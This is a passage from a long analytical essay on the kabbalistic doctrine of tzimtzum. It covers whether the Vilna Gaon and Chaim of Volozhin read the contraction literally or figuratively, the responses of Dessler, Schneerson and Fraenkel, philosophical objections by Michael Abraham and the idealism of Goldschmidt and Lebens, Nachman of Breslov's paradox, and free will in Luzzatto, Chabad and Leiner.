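Chaim of Volozhin's figurative reading is the strongest evidence that the Gaon also read tzimtzum figuratively, because Chaim knew him personally. Menachem Mendel Schneerson claimed that Chaim disagreed with the Gaon. Yosef Leib Sussman, a Jerusalem kabbalist, wrote him several letters about this. Sussman thought it absurd that a pupil who adored the Gaon would reject his view on such a basic question. According to Naor, Schneerson did not reply. The reader who commented on Sedley's post adds that a pupil who changed the doctrine would probably have defended the change.

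These are reasonable arguments, but Chaim did not follow his master in everything. *Rabbi Hayyim of Volozhin's Polemic with Hassidism* (Shuchat, 2018) notes that Chaim never signed a ban against the Hasidim and welcomed Hasidic students to his academy. When a relative was drawn to Hasidism, Chaim did not try to stop him, but asked him to make Talmud study his main service of God, to keep the Talmud's laws, and not to speak about the Gaon.

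Shuchat also points out that many of the sources on the Gaon and Hasidism come from Chaim, which makes it hard to separate the Gaon's opinions from Chaim's. Chaim's loyalty makes it unlikely that the Gaon was a literalist like Ricchi, but it does not show that the Gaon had already worked out the theory of two sides found in *Nefesh ha-Chaim*.

### Dessler's proposal and Schneerson's reply

In the 1930s Eliyahu Dessler, a rabbi in London, wanted to announce that there had never been a theological dispute about the contraction. He was a leading teacher of Musar, a movement devoted to ethical self-discipline. In a 1938 letter that Fraenkel quotes, he wrote that his generation needed unity and should learn that "there are no differences of opinion in the essence of these issues".

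Dessler knew Chabad's thought well. One of his teachers had studied with Eizik of Homel, who thought that Mitnagdim barely shared the belief that all is God. Dessler did not accept that conclusion, and a passage that Ross quotes from him suggests why. He thought that the statement "there is none but him" implies that creation does not really exist, but that no one inside creation can grasp this. In his view, all human understanding is relative to the created world, and each person has only the truth available from his own position. Someone who thinks this way can easily treat two schools' accounts as partial descriptions of the same thing.

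According to Naor, Dessler asked Yitzhak Horowitz, a Chabad fundraiser staying at his house, to sign the announcement. The proposal eventually reached Schneerson, then living in Paris. He replied in February 1939 in a letter to Yerachmiel Benjaminson, another London rabbi.

Schneerson was amazed that anyone who had studied kabbalah could think that all the approaches led in one direction. Luria's own pupils had disagreed radically about the contraction, he wrote, and later generations had continued their disagreements. He was right about the pupils, as Vital's and ibn Tabul's accounts show. Schneerson then combined the two questions, withdrawal or concealment and light or source, into four positions:

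| Kind of contraction | What it affected | Who held this view, according to Schneerson |
|---|---|---|
| Literal withdrawal | God's essence | The Mitnagdim of Shneur Zalman's time, apparently including the Gaon |
| Literal withdrawal | Only the light | He names nobody |
| Figurative concealment | The source of the light as well | Chaim of Volozhin |
| Figurative concealment | Only the light, and only its lowest level | Chabad |

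His evidence about the Mitnagdim is weaker than the neat scheme suggests. He says they explained God's presence everywhere as providence, and cites the *Tanya* passage and, more tentatively, the allegedly forged letter in *Beit Rebbi*. He also cites public notices in which Mitnagdim argued that God's presence everywhere would contradict the laws about prayer and study in filthy places. But Chaim shared this worry and still believed that God fills those places. The notices therefore show that Mitnagdim feared the practical effects of Hasidic teaching, but not necessarily that they thought God had left.

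Schneerson suggested that Chaim had departed from the Gaon after reading Chabad books, especially the *Tanya*, but admitted that he had no definite proof.

He had better grounds for separating Chaim from Chabad. *Introduction* quotes Chaim's statement that the contraction is a concealment, not a departure, and that God's essence is hidden from our grasp. Chabad teaches that the contraction does not conceal the essence. The gap between these views may be small, however, since Chabad does not think creatures can grasp God's essence either. The disagreement is over whether the contraction is the reason they cannot.

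The reader who commented on Sedley's post objects that the distinction between Ein Sof and its light comes from the *Tanya*, so using it to classify the Gaon distorts his view. The objection is fair if the Gaon thought that kabbalists never speak about God's essence, because he would have refused to say whether the contraction affected it. The phrase about "limited superintendence" is closest to the position that Schneerson named no one as holding, that God really gives less than he could. But the match is only approximate, since the Gaon may have understood this reduction figuratively too.

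### Fraenkel's reconciliation and Naor's objections

In *Nefesh HaTzimtzum* (2015), Fraenkel tried to prove what Dessler had wanted to announce, that the two camps agreed. He argues that the Gaon, Chaim, Shneur Zalman and Elyashiv all confined the contraction to Malkhut, God's attribute of kingship, and so left everything above it unchanged. On this account, God seems to have withdrawn when viewed from below but is as present as ever when viewed from above. People who speak of God's absence and people who speak of his presence would therefore be describing the same event.

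Fraenkel supports this by comparing the passage in which Elyashiv restricts every contraction to Malkhut with a line in the *Tanya* that calls God's kingship the attribute of contraction and concealment. He finds the same idea in Schneerson's claim that the contraction affected only part of the light. Thus a Mitnaged who called himself a literalist and a Chabad leader who rejected literalism put the contraction in the same place.

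Naor accepts that the distinction between God's perspective and ours is useful, but thinks Fraenkel relies on it too much. He sees no reason to assume that every literalist outside the Sabbatian movement was describing how things look to creatures, and that every figurative reader was describing how they are for God. Ricchi, for example, assigned the two perspectives the other way round.

Fraenkel answered that Naor had ignored his central claim about Malkhut and spent the review on side issues. The complaint is justified, but the claim does not settle the dispute. It concerns where the contraction happened, while the two sides disagreed about whether God's light was actually withdrawn there or only hidden. Elyashiv certainly thought the disagreement was real, since he accused kabbalists who denied the world's reality of destroying the Torah.

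We also learn little about the Gaon from the comparison, because the two passages are by Shneur Zalman and Elyashiv. Fraenkel needs an equally clear statement by the Gaon himself, but he does not quote one in his essay on the book.

The two camps admired each other despite their theological disagreement. Kook once told a Hasidic leader that he had learned his Hasidism from *Nefesh ha-Chaim*. According to Naor, Schneerson once praised the book so warmly at a family meal that his brother-in-law joked Hasidim should start studying it. Naor concludes that the two camps may have to make peace without agreeing about the contraction.

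### A dispute about how to live

Ross thinks the camps shared a theology in which, from God's side, nothing exists besides him. On this reading, they disagreed about how his relation to the world appears from our side, and so about whether worshippers should try to overcome their sense of being separate from God or serve him within the world as they find it.

This fits Shneur Zalman and Chaim well. But Ross treats Chaim as the spokesman for the Mitnagdim, and *Nefesh ha-Chaim* was published more than 25 years after the Gaon died. Her account shows that the theologies of the two camps had become very close by then, but not that they were equally close in 1772, when the bans began.

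Historians have also looked beyond the doctrine of God for the cause of the quarrel. In Shuchat's summary, Simon Dubnov thought that the rabbis were protecting Torah study and their own authority from a movement that put emotion and devotion first. Jacob Katz emphasised the tzaddik, the charismatic Hasidic leader who replaced the traditional rabbi. Hayyim Hillel Ben-Sasson was the first to distinguish the Gaon, who acted from religious conviction, from Vilna's communal leaders, who were resisting a new social order. Shuchat agrees that the religious disagreement was serious, and he finds much of it in Chaim's recorded answers to his pupils.

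Many of those answers are about whether spiritual insight can justify changing the law. The Talmud praises a "transgression for the sake of heaven", and its example is Yael, a married woman who slept with the enemy general Sisera to kill him. Some Hasidic leaders applied the idea more widely. Elimelekh of Lizhensk taught that the tzaddik also commits transgressions for heaven's sake, to connect with sinners and help them. His pupil Yaakov Yitzhak, known as the Seer of Lublin, said that someone could recite the Shema or pray after the proper time if this would bring him closer to God. He said that even an inner voice telling the person this was wrong might come from the evil inclination.

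Chaim replied that this permission had ended when God gave the Torah at Sinai, and that Yael was not an Israelite. He argued that if good intentions were enough, no one would need 613 commandments, because people could do whatever they thought heaven wanted.

He reported that the Gaon was equally wary of private revelation. Heavenly messengers had repeatedly offered to teach the Gaon, but he sent them away because he wanted to understand the Torah by his own effort. When Chaim asked whether his saintly brother could listen to such a messenger, the Gaon answered that Joseph Caro, author of the standard code of Jewish law, had listened to one. But Caro had lived two centuries earlier, in the Holy Land, and the Gaon thought no revelation outside the Holy Land could now be free of impurity.

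On this point Chaim's stories agree with the disputed letter of 1797, in which Shneur Zalman complains that the Gaon would not believe that Hasidic masters had received their teaching from the prophet Elijah. A forger could have known about the Gaon's attitude, so the agreement does not prove that the letter is authentic. But it suggests that the camps disagreed about who could speak with authority about God, whatever the Gaon thought about the contraction.

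A person's view of the contraction does not decide whether they would obey a voice from heaven against the law. Someone who thought that God was in every stone might still refuse. Shneur Zalman, who believed that God had never left, also wrote a strict code of Jewish law. Fraenkel notes that the *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard Lithuanian work on the law, often cites it.

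## Whether creatures are real if God never left

Shneur Zalman and Chaim of Volozhin both said that God hides from creatures, but also that from God's perspective nothing else exists. Michael Abraham, in his lecture series *God and the World*, asks who God could then be hiding from, since hiding requires someone else who fails to see him.

### Hidden from whom?

Abraham has three objections to the figurative reading. It denies that people exist, which they perceive directly. It also turns the contraction into a parable, but a parable needs a listener, and he asks whether God is telling parables to himself. Finally, a parable has to stand for something, but once this one is explained, the infinite light fills everything as before, so there is no event for the story to represent.

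The first complaint rests on Descartes' argument that whoever doubts his own existence must exist in order to doubt. Abraham put it more bluntly in *Tzimtzum Not Literally*, an online exchange from 2021, where he argued that if the contraction was only figurative, then he, his correspondent and the cat in his yard are all divinity, and "I do not exist". When the correspondent assumed that he was troubled by God's presence in bathrooms, Abraham answered that he had no quarrel with that, because his problem was logical, not theological. His objection is harder to escape than Elyashiv's, which was about the commandments, because it applies even to someone who cares nothing for them.

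During the lecture, a listener replied that the world only seems to exist. Abraham asked to whom it seems so, since on this view the person it seems to doesn't exist either. He is right, because even if everything a dreamer sees is unreal, the dreamer must exist to see it.

The listener then made a better suggestion, that God did create a world but never withdrew from it. Abraham asked whether this world is God or something else. If it is something else, he said, the contraction was literal, because that is all he means by a literal contraction.

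That definition makes the argument too easy to win. Ricchi and Ergas disagreed about whether something of God withdrew, and a person can deny that anything did while believing that God made other things. The two questions become one only if God's presence in a place keeps everything else out, as Emden thought. The philosophers Tyron Goldschmidt and Samuel Lebens (2020) doubt this in *Divine contractions*, pointing out that a statue and its lump of clay are in exactly the same place. The usual worries about two things sharing a place may not apply to God, who is not material. So the listener's position is consistent, but he can no longer say, in the strictest sense, that nothing exists besides God.

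A reader pressed Abraham on the same point in 2022. Abraham had written in a book that a figurative contraction leaves only two options, pantheism, in which the world is God, and idealism, in which things exist only as ideas in a mind. In the exchange published as Abraham's *Trilogy*, the reader quoted Adin Steinsaltz, who wrote that the world draws its life from God but remains "on a different level, essentially other". Abraham asked in reply whether Chabad, then, also takes the contraction literally. The two men hardly differed in their view of the world itself, but they disagreed about whether the *Tanya*, with its talk of nothingness, allows for that view.

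Abraham's objection therefore defeats the claim that only God exists, but it does little against the weaker claim that only God exists *independently*. Figurative readers have made both claims, often without distinguishing them, and several want to keep the stronger one.

### Whose ignorance?

One way to keep the idea of concealment is to say that God hides from something within himself. In Ross's description of the figurative reading, the concealment lets "various elements of God's infinity" regard themselves as separate, although they remain merged with the whole. This gives God someone to hide from, but it also gives him elements, and everyone in this dispute agreed that he has no parts. If the ignorant person is one of God's elements, then God also seems to be ignorant of something.

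In the next lecture of his series, Abraham recalls a chess master who advised him as a boy to practise by playing against himself, because neither side could rely on the other to overlook its plan. He tells the story to show that people cannot live by something they know to be false, but it also illustrates the trouble with a God who hides from himself. Abraham admits that he somehow fooled himself anyway, partly from laziness, but a perfectly simple God would lack the divided mind that makes this possible.

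Drob suggests another reply when he calls creation, in its very essence, "that which does not know". If to be a creature is to have a limited view, the creature and the concealment come into being together, so no creature has to exist before God can hide from it. But a stone does not know anything either, and nobody would say that God has deceived it. Drob explains why creatures are limited, but not how there can be somebody who has those limits, which is what Abraham wants to know.

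Abraham's own solution comes from Shem Tov Gefen, a Jewish writer on mathematics, philosophy and prophecy. Abraham thinks it is more accurate to say that a perfectly flat sheet in a three-dimensional room has no volume than that its volume is zero, as people tend to say, because volume applies only to things with three dimensions. Similarly, someone blind from birth does not see at all, rather than seeing a black field. Gefen proposed that the world relates to God as the sheet relates to the room. Creatures take up none of God's space, so he never had to clear any for them. They are therefore real from our perspective, even though nothing happened from God's.

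This solves the problem of how there can be space for creatures, and Abraham says that he can think of no other solution. But it does not make creatures non-existent from God's side, because someone standing in the room can see the sheet, measure its area and tell it from a second sheet. Abraham stresses that the relation is lopsided, since three dimensions include two. The comparison shows how creatures could exist without taking anything away from God, which is a weaker claim than that nothing exists besides him.

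### Three arguments that the world is an idea

Goldschmidt and Lebens accept one of the two options that Abraham thought absurd. They argue that anyone who believes in an all-powerful, perfectly rational and perfectly good God should be an idealist even before hearing of Luria.

They describe three kinds of idealism. In George Berkeley's eighteenth-century version, there are minds, God's and ours, and ideas in those minds, but no mind is an idea. In "Tame Hassidic Idealism", people and material objects are ideas in God's mind, and some of those ideas are themselves minds. In "Radical Hassidic Idealism", God's mind is the only one. He has ideas *of* other minds, but an idea of a mind is not a mind, just as the idea of red is not red.

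Their first argument is from God's power:

1. God is omnipotent, so his will is completely effective.
2. Every feature that an object might have lacked therefore depends wholly on God's willing it.
3. If all such features of a thing depend wholly on a mind's willing them, the thing is an idea in that mind.
4. So everything other than God is an idea in God's mind.

Most believers will hesitate to accept the third premise. Goldschmidt and Lebens defend it as the best explanation for why many examples fit it and none contradict it. They say the movement of a raised arm and the colours on a painter's canvas are not exceptions, because neither depends *wholly* on the mind. But they concede that people's ideas have features that nobody chose or even noticed, and that perhaps no human mind meets the premise's condition. In that case, no human examples support the premise, and it rests on a feeling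 that whatever a will controls completely must be mental.

A critic can say that God's will causes a tree as fire causes smoke, without the tree being made of will. Goldschmidt and Lebens reply that God gives the tree its being at every moment, which makes God more like someone dreaming up a tree than planting one. They use the philosopher Kenneth Pearce's distinction between a will that causes what it wills and a will that *grounds* it, meaning that the thing exists simply in virtue of being willed. Shneur Zalman took the same step from continuous creation, and a literalist can reject it here too, agreeing that the tree would vanish without God but denying that it is one of God's thoughts.

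The second argument starts from the premise that a perfectly rational God does nothing pointless. It is also assumed that he made the world for the sake of our moral and experiential lives. If Berkeley's kind of world is even possible, those lives could go on without matter, since people would have the same experiences and face the same choices. Matter would then be pointless, so God did not make any.

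They give two more versions of the argument. If a divine idea can also be a mind, God had no reason to make minds that were more than his ideas. And if ideas *of* minds would serve equally well, he had no reason to make other minds at all.

Someone could object to the first step by citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences he liked. Most people say they would refuse to plug in for life because they want contact with something real, so perhaps a real material world is worth having. Goldschmidt and Lebens answer that a world of ideas still contains other souls and real moral opportunities, which the machine lacks. This answer works for Berkeley's world but not at the last step, where the other souls have gone too. *Theism Does Not Give Birth to Idealism* (2023), a reply in *Philosophia Christi*, focuses on this argument from rationality and argues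 that Hassidic Idealism conflicts with God's freedom.

The third argument, from God's goodness, leads directly to the radical view. A perfectly good, knowing and rational God would not create a world if he could create a better one. But he could always create a better one by adding another happy rabbit. So he has created no world and only imagines one.

The usual defence is that God may pick any world above some minimum standard. Goldschmidt and Lebens answer with an argument from Daniel Rubio. The worst of the acceptable worlds would be a poor choice, so a rational God rules it out. Another world is then the worst, so he rules that out too, and so on until none are left. Rubio concludes that goodness and rationality do not bind God. Goldschmidt and Lebens prefer to keep God's goodness and give up the created world.

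They then have to explain why God may imagine a world that he would refuse to make. They answer that a good author can write about terrible things he would never do, because his characters' suffering is not real to him. This defense works only if nobody actually suffers. A decent novelist would stop writing if writing about a burned child caused a child to burn. The third argument therefore succeeds only if human pain hurts nobody, and most people have better evidence that it hurts someone than they have for any premise about rabbits.

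### What would contract

The arguments do give the contraction a clear sense. Goldschmidt and Lebens think a shortage of space is a poor reason for it, since God's infinity need not mean that he extends through space, just as the natural numbers are infinite but take up no space. They suggest that Vital's light may stand for some perfection of God's that leaves no *logical* room for a world outside him.

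If the first argument is sound, everything an omnipotent God made would be an idea in his mind, so omnipotence would be such a perfection. A literalist can infer that God limited his omnipotence to make something outside his mind. A radical idealist infers instead that God kept his omnipotence and made nothing outside his mind, so the contraction is only an appearance.

In their third argument, the world God imagines includes God as a character, and since that character made an imperfect world, he cannot be perfectly good and rational. Goldschmidt and Lebens accept this, calling it a kind of divine hiddenness and connecting it with God's warning to Moses that nobody can see his face and live. On their view, God's goodness contracts inside the story but stays whole outside it, which is close to Chaim's distinction between our side and God's. But Chaim would hardly have agreed that the God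 who gave the commandments is less than perfectly good.

They also offer the literalist a defence. There may be several ways of being perfect that exclude one another. For example, a being who can do anything can do wrong, but a perfectly good being cannot, so perhaps no being could be both omnipotent and perfectly good. Some goods may be open to God only if he is alone, and others, such as lordship, only if he has creatures. By creating, he would exchange some of these goods for others and be no less perfect. Real people could then exist outside God's mind, and the contraction would affect only how his perfection shows itself. The literalist then need not say that God damaged himself, though God still seems to change by making the exchange.

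### Can a character be somebody?

In the play, Hamlet is a prince of Denmark who thinks and feels, but outside it he is an idea that Shakespeare had. Radical idealists say the same of everyone. On their view, a reader of this sentence has a mind within God's imagination, but at the level where God does the imagining, she is only an idea.

This gives Goldschmidt and Lebens a reply to the argument from Descartes. Hamlet could say "I think, therefore I am", and within the play he would be right. So saying it truly does not prove that a person is outside a story.

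Comparing creatures to characters in a story is the cleverest answer to Abraham, but it does not succeed. When a playwright gives a character a headache, it is true in the play that the character's head hurts, but no actual head hurts. A person with a headache knows that the pain is actually occurring, not just that it occurs in some story. Hamlet cannot investigate whether he is real or fictional because there is nobody there to investigate, so anyone who can wonder about this is more than a fictional character.

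The comparison also clashes with what Goldschmidt and Lebens say about God's purpose. They argue that Shakespeare had no reason to make a flesh-and-blood Hamlet, because he wanted a character for the theatre. But they assume that God created the world entirely for our benefit, or perhaps to express himself. Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet* for Hamlet's benefit, and describing a benefit in a story does not give it to anyone.

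The tame version does much better, because in it some of God's ideas really do think, feel and bleed. The natural objection is that ideas cannot think. Goldschmidt and Lebens reply that this claim needs an argument, and they cite Hume's followers, who think while believing that they are nothing but ideas.

The reply is fair, although human experience offers no example of such an idea. When a novelist says that a character surprised her, only she feels the surprise. But God might be able to do what novelists cannot, and nobody in the debate has shown that it is impossible for a thinking subject to depend at every moment on someone else's thought for its existence.

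Abraham also objects to idealism in general. He compares the figurative reading to Tlön, a planet in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. As Abraham tells it, the inhabitants believe in properties but not in things that have them, so they can treat a table's whiteness, the darkness outside and the breeze from a fan as a single object. He argues that we have a reason to group the table's whiteness with its legs, and not with the breeze, only if the table is real. A tame idealist can answer that the whiteness and the legs belong together because God thinks of the table as one thing and the breeze as another.

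On the tame view, then, the answer to Abraham's question is that God hides from people, who are real subjects even though they exist only because he thinks of them. The drawback is that "there is nothing besides him" now has to mean that nothing exists separately from him. Similarly, the Baal Shem Tov told worshippers to consider themselves "empty and void" except for the soul within them, which is a portion of God, and Goldschmidt and Lebens take him to mean that people do exist, but derivatively.

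Even so, Goldschmidt and Lebens end by recommending the radical version. Lebens's later book, *Principles of Judaism*, includes a similar doctrine. *Analytic Hasidism*, a response to the book, summarises it as the view that "we exist only in God's imagination". Goldschmidt and Lebens tell anyone who feels demoted that wanting to be as real as God is profane, like building the tower of Babel. But a person can insist that his headache is really happening without wanting to be as real as God.

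### Kook's comparison with Kant

Abraham Isaac Kook, the chief rabbi who admired *Nefesh ha-Chaim*, compared its distinction between God's point of view and ours to one in Immanuel Kant's philosophy. Kant separated things as they are in themselves from things as they appear to beings with our senses and understanding. According to Ross, Kook noticed that the figurative readers use their distinction in much the same way as Kant used his.

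Abraham explains Kant with the example of a white table. The whiteness arises in the mind of whoever looks at the table, and a different brain might see another colour or even hear the table. Similarly, a tree that falls where nobody can hear it produces a pressure wave but no sound. Yet people who call the table white are not mistaken, and Abraham denies that they are limited, because perceiving a table means fitting it into one's own ways of perceiving, and there is no better kind of perception that they lack.

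This helps Chaim. Like colour, the differences between a study hall and a filthy alley could belong to the world as creatures experience it, without anyone being deceived.

Ross points out that the comparison is imperfect, because Kant was unsure about the nature of things in themselves, whereas the kabbalists doubted the reality of this world and were certain only of God's infinite unity. Kook also saw this difference. He dismissed a graspable infinity as a contradiction, fit for someone descended from idolaters, such as Kant.

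Kant held that people can use the concepts "one" and "many" for knowledge only within experience, so he could not have said that reality in itself is a single being or that it contains no people. His account also includes someone to whom things appear. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he wrote that in thinking I am aware *that* I am, though not of what I am in myself. A figurative reader who counts the perceiver as one more appearance removes the person required by Kant's distinction between appearances and things in themselves.

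So a figurative reader can use Kant's defence of the everyday world only if he is as cautious as Kant about the reality behind it. He can base that caution on Ross's point that the reality behind "God's side" is beyond words. If no description fits that reality, then "creatures do not exist there" doesn't fit it either, and nobody is entitled to assert it.

### Nachman's paradox

Nachman of Breslov (1772–1810), a Hasidic master and great-grandson of the Baal Shem Tov, thought people should stop trying to solve the problem. He discusses it mainly in teaching 64 of the first part of his *Likutei Moharan*. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Thought of Rav Nachman of Breslov* describes this teaching as his most fundamental.

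In *The Empty Void*, Avraham Greenbaum's translation of the teaching, Nachman first explains why God created the world, and his reason is much like the one Vital gave. God wanted to reveal his love, and without a creation there would have been nobody to show it to. Nachman then retells Luria's account of the vacated space.

*Breslov Kabbalah* describes a paradox about the vacated space. God must be absent from it, because otherwise there would be no room for a world. But he must also be present, because nothing can exist without him to sustain it. Nachman held that both are true, and that people will be able to understand this only in the future. According to Tzaddik Center's *Limits of the Mind*, he concluded that any solution they reach before then will be false. That would include the solutions of Ricchi, Shneur Zalman and Gefen.

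Nachman was less interested in cosmology than in people who lose their faith. He thought that one kind of heresy comes from the vacated space. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The 'Empty Space' (2)* compares a person who has fallen into that space to someone whose God has died. God's absence no longer makes him long for God, because for him there is no God to long for. Nachman said that the people of Israel overcome this heresy through faith, which goes beyond all forms of wisdom, and he offered such a person no argument. Later in the teaching, translated in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Niggun (V)*, a righteous leader who is silent like Moses raises the fallen souls with a melody. Nachman also warned against too much talk, which he compared to the excess of light that broke Luria's vessels.

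Whether this is an answer depends on what Nachman was asking people to accept. If God is present in the space and absent from it in exactly the same sense, then in ordinary logic any conclusion follows, including that there is no God. Nachman probably did not mean that, because he expected the matter to become clear one day, and a contradiction would be no clearer later. He seems to have meant that the two statements fit together in a way nobody can yet see.

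People can reasonably hold two conflicting beliefs in that spirit if they have strong separate grounds for each. For about two decades in the early twentieth century, physicists treated light as a wave in some experiments and as particles in others, because they had good measurements for each but no theory that covered both. Nachman's two beliefs are not equally well supported. Anyone who accepts continuous creation has a reason to think that God is in the space. But the argument for God's absence assumes that a present God would leave no room for anything else, and the example of the statue and its clay makes that doubtful. When one of two conflicting beliefs has weak support, it is usually better to give it up than to accept the conflict.

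Other readers of Luria have been more hopeful about reason. New Kabbalah's *A Rational Mystical Ascent* finds in Chabad's thought a way to understand all opposites as stages of one developing whole, and claims that a thinker can explain rationally how the opposites depend on each other. If so, Nachman was wrong to say that nobody can do this now.

But Nachman also insisted on the absence because some people look at the world, find no God in it, and cannot be argued out of this. A figurative reader would tell them that God is only hiding, but Nachman thought this kind of explanation could not persuade them. His advice may be good even if his metaphysics is unfinished. It has one advantage over the radical figurative reading, which is that it treats the person who falls into the space, doubts God and hears the melody as real throughout.

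## Whether human choice is free in the vacated space

A person can be real without being free. Suppose a woman who is short of money finds a purse on an empty park bench, with cash and the owner's address inside. Deuteronomy tells anyone who finds lost property to return it and not to "hide" from the duty. Most people would give her credit for returning the purse only if she was free to keep it. Several Jewish writers have held that God contracted so that people could make choices like hers, but they did not all mean the same kind of freedom.

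### Authorship, distance and mastery

In the simplest sense, a choice is free if nobody else determines it. This can be called the authorship test. If a hypnotist planted a woman's decision to return a purse, the decision fails the test even though she feels free.

Many believers worry that no one is free because God knows the future. Samuel Lebens sets out their reasoning in a discussion below his essay for the Association for the Philosophy of Judaism, *The Izbicer Rebbe and Freewill*. If God knows that the woman will return the purse, it is a fact that she will, so she cannot choose otherwise and is not free. Tyron Goldschmidt replies that it is implausible to infer "she cannot do otherwise" from "she will". He is right, because the fact that she will return the purse implies only that she won't keep it. God's knowledge threatens her authorship of the act only if it also causes her to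 return the purse.

A person can also make her own choice under so much pressure that it hardly counts as free. If the owner were standing next to the bench, almost anyone would hand over the purse. John Hick (1922–2012), a British philosopher of religion, thought that God keeps an "epistemic distance" from people, a distance in knowledge rather than space. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* explains that Hick saw the world as ambiguous and thought it does not force anyone to believe in God, so finding God and continuing to trust him take effort. Hick called this "cognitive freedom" and considered it the only kind of freedom that could give finite persons genuine, though relative, independence from God.

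Hick's readers disagree about whether the distance protects the freedom to believe in God or the freedom to choose between good and evil, according to *An epistemically distant God?*, a critique of his view. The second freedom does not seem to require doubt about God, since the Israelites in Exodus make a golden calf about forty days after hearing God's voice at Sinai. The distance test used here is therefore whether a person can choose without God's presence overwhelming her at that moment, whatever she believes about him.

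The political philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of a master, an idea he traces to the Romans in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). The Romans thought that a free person could make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever anyone else wanted. A slave lacked this security "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual example of a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone but has the right to whip them whenever he likes. These slaves are largely free if freedom means only that nobody interferes, but Pettit thinks they are unfree because they live at their master's mercy.

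In his earlier work, Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere in someone's choices at will and with impunity. The mastery test is therefore whether anyone has this power over the chooser, even if it goes unused.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. The kindly master's slave may be the author of her choice, deciding for herself what to cook, but she still has a master. A prisoner may never feel the presence of a warden who watches him through one-way glass, but the warden can still lock the door.

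### Luzzatto: a good that people earn

Moshe Chaim Luzzatto (1707–1746), a kabbalist from Padua, gave the fullest account of why God would limit himself for the sake of human choice. In *Derekh Hashem* ("The Way of God"), he claims that God creates to give good to others, and that the best good is one the receiver owns by having earned it. So God made both good and evil and gave people the ability to choose between them.

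Kabbalists call an unearned good "bread of shame", because someone who eats at another person's table is embarrassed to look at his host. In *Da'at Tevunot*, a dialogue between the intellect and the soul, Luzzatto argues that God could have made people perfect from the start, but held back his power and made them incomplete so that they could complete themselves. His *Kalach Pitchei Chokhmah* ("138 Openings of Wisdom") explains the contraction in these terms, as God's choice to set aside his limitlessness and act in a limited way.

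An obvious objection to the argument from shame is that God could have made people who feel no shame at receiving gifts. Luzzatto argues more convincingly that God's perfection is his own, so people who have acquired some of their own goodness resemble him more closely than people who received all of it.

This is a real limit on what God does, but it does not require his essence to leave the world. Luzzatto held that kabbalists speak only about God's will, never about his essence. Quotations from the Vilna Gaon about God's will and "limited superintendence" fit a similar view.

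In Luzzatto's account, people must make their own choices, because they cannot earn anything through a decision that God made for them. They must also be at some distance from God, because evil has to be a real temptation. But Luzzatto did not think that God had given up control of the world. In *Da'at Tevunot*, God governs partly by reward and punishment, which respond to what people do, and partly by a deeper plan that will bring creation to perfection whatever they do, so people can choose their part in history but cannot change how it ends.

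### Chabad: a temptation that has to look real

Shneur Zalman thought that God hides because a king needs subjects who feel separate from him. In the first part of the *Tanya*, he describes how a person experiences this separation. Everyone's divine soul and animal soul fight over the body as two kings fight over a town, each wanting the inhabitants to obey it alone.

He also uses a parable from the Zohar about a king who hires a woman to tempt his son. She does her best to seduce the prince, but she hopes he will refuse her, because she serves the king. If the prince knew who had hired her, refusing would be easy and would prove very little. In the same way, the impulse to keep the purse has to feel like a real rival to God, though God is the source of that impulse.

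In the parable, concealment gives the woman the distance she needs to tempt the prince. But the king arranges the temptation, watches the result and can stop it whenever he likes, so the prince remains subject to his father's power even though he cannot feel it.

It is harder to show that the woman herself is the source of her choice. Shneur Zalman held that God's thought of a table brings the table into existence. If this is also true of actions, then God knows about a theft through the same thought that creates it, and Goldschmidt's answer about foreknowledge no longer helps. A Chabad thinker could reply that God supplies the woman's existence and her power to choose, while she decides how to use that power, much as an electricity company supplies current to whichever lamp she switches on. But in continuous creation God also supplies the switch, and he has to recreate the woman in a specific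 state, either reaching for the purse or leaving it alone.

Literalists face the same difficulty, since they also believe in continuous creation. Both sides have to say that God creates the woman while she is choosing but does not make the choice for her. That may be possible, but neither withdrawal nor concealment explains how.

### Leiner: "even fear of Heaven"

Mordechai Yosef Leiner (1801–1854), a Hasidic master in the Polish town of Izbica, denied that people are ultimately the source of their choices. In the Talmud, Rabbi Chanina teaches that "everything is in the hands of Heaven, except for fear of Heaven". Sefaria's *The Intersection of Free Will and Fear of Heaven* explains this to mean that people are free to serve God or not. Leiner changed the ending, so that everything is in the hands of Heaven, *even* the fear of Heaven.

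In discussing the biblical story of Joseph, Silverstein says Leiner is famous for the idea that all human actions are part of God's plan. Joseph tells the brothers who sold him into slavery that they meant him harm but God meant it for good. This seems to make the brothers responsible for their intention and God for the outcome, but Leiner's idea would put God behind the intention too.

Leiner's followers softened this by distinguishing two perspectives. According to a note in Sefaria's edition of a work by his grandson, Gershon Henoch of Radzin, there is free will from the human perspective and only providence from the higher one. The note places the higher perspective in the world of Emanation, where, according to the Zohar literature, there is no sin or death. This is close to Chaim of Volozhin's distinction between God's side and ours, but Leiner's school openly concluded that choice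 is how things appear to us.

Tzadok ha-Kohen Rabinowitz, a pupil of Leiner and a critic of Ricchi, applied the idea to repentance. In a lecture on free will, Abraham cites Tzadok's teaching that the heart of repentance comes when God "enlightens" a person's eyes, meaning that the person comes to understand that even their sin was God's will. This understanding could save the woman from despair if she keeps the purse and later regrets it, but she can also use it as an excuse if she thinks of it while she is still standing at the bench.

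Lebens defends Leiner with the same comparison between people and fictional characters that he and Goldschmidt use for idealism. On his reading, which he credits largely to Rabbi Herzl Hefter, Leiner thought that to be real is to be imagined by God. God imagines people as free, so their freedom is as real as anything else about them. In the play, Hamlet decides for himself whether to challenge his uncle, even though Shakespeare, as the author, made that decision. Likewise, God does not interfere with anyone's choices as a character in the story, but he determines all of them as its author.

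Goldschmidt objects that this only labels an action as free. A free person can do something and can also refrain from it, and picturing her as acting "freely" does not give her both abilities. The philosopher Aaron Segal states the problem as a dilemma. Suppose God imagines a story in which nothing determines our actions. If it follows that nothing really determines them, the conflict with God's control returns. If it doesn't follow, we have learned only that we are free in the story, and anyone can be free in a false story.

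Segal's dilemma is very hard to answer. Lebens says that freedom in the story is the only freedom we normally care about, because the story is where we live. But a person who worries about being a puppet will not feel better on hearing that the puppet show is about free people. Lebens himself says this is not his preferred solution.

Lebens also repeats Leiner's example of parents who see their newborn and feel that this child had to exist, although the conception depended on many accidents. He presents the feeling as a glimpse of the higher perspective, from which everything is necessary. It may be better evidence of the parents' love for their child than of necessity.

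### Sacks: freedom to grow

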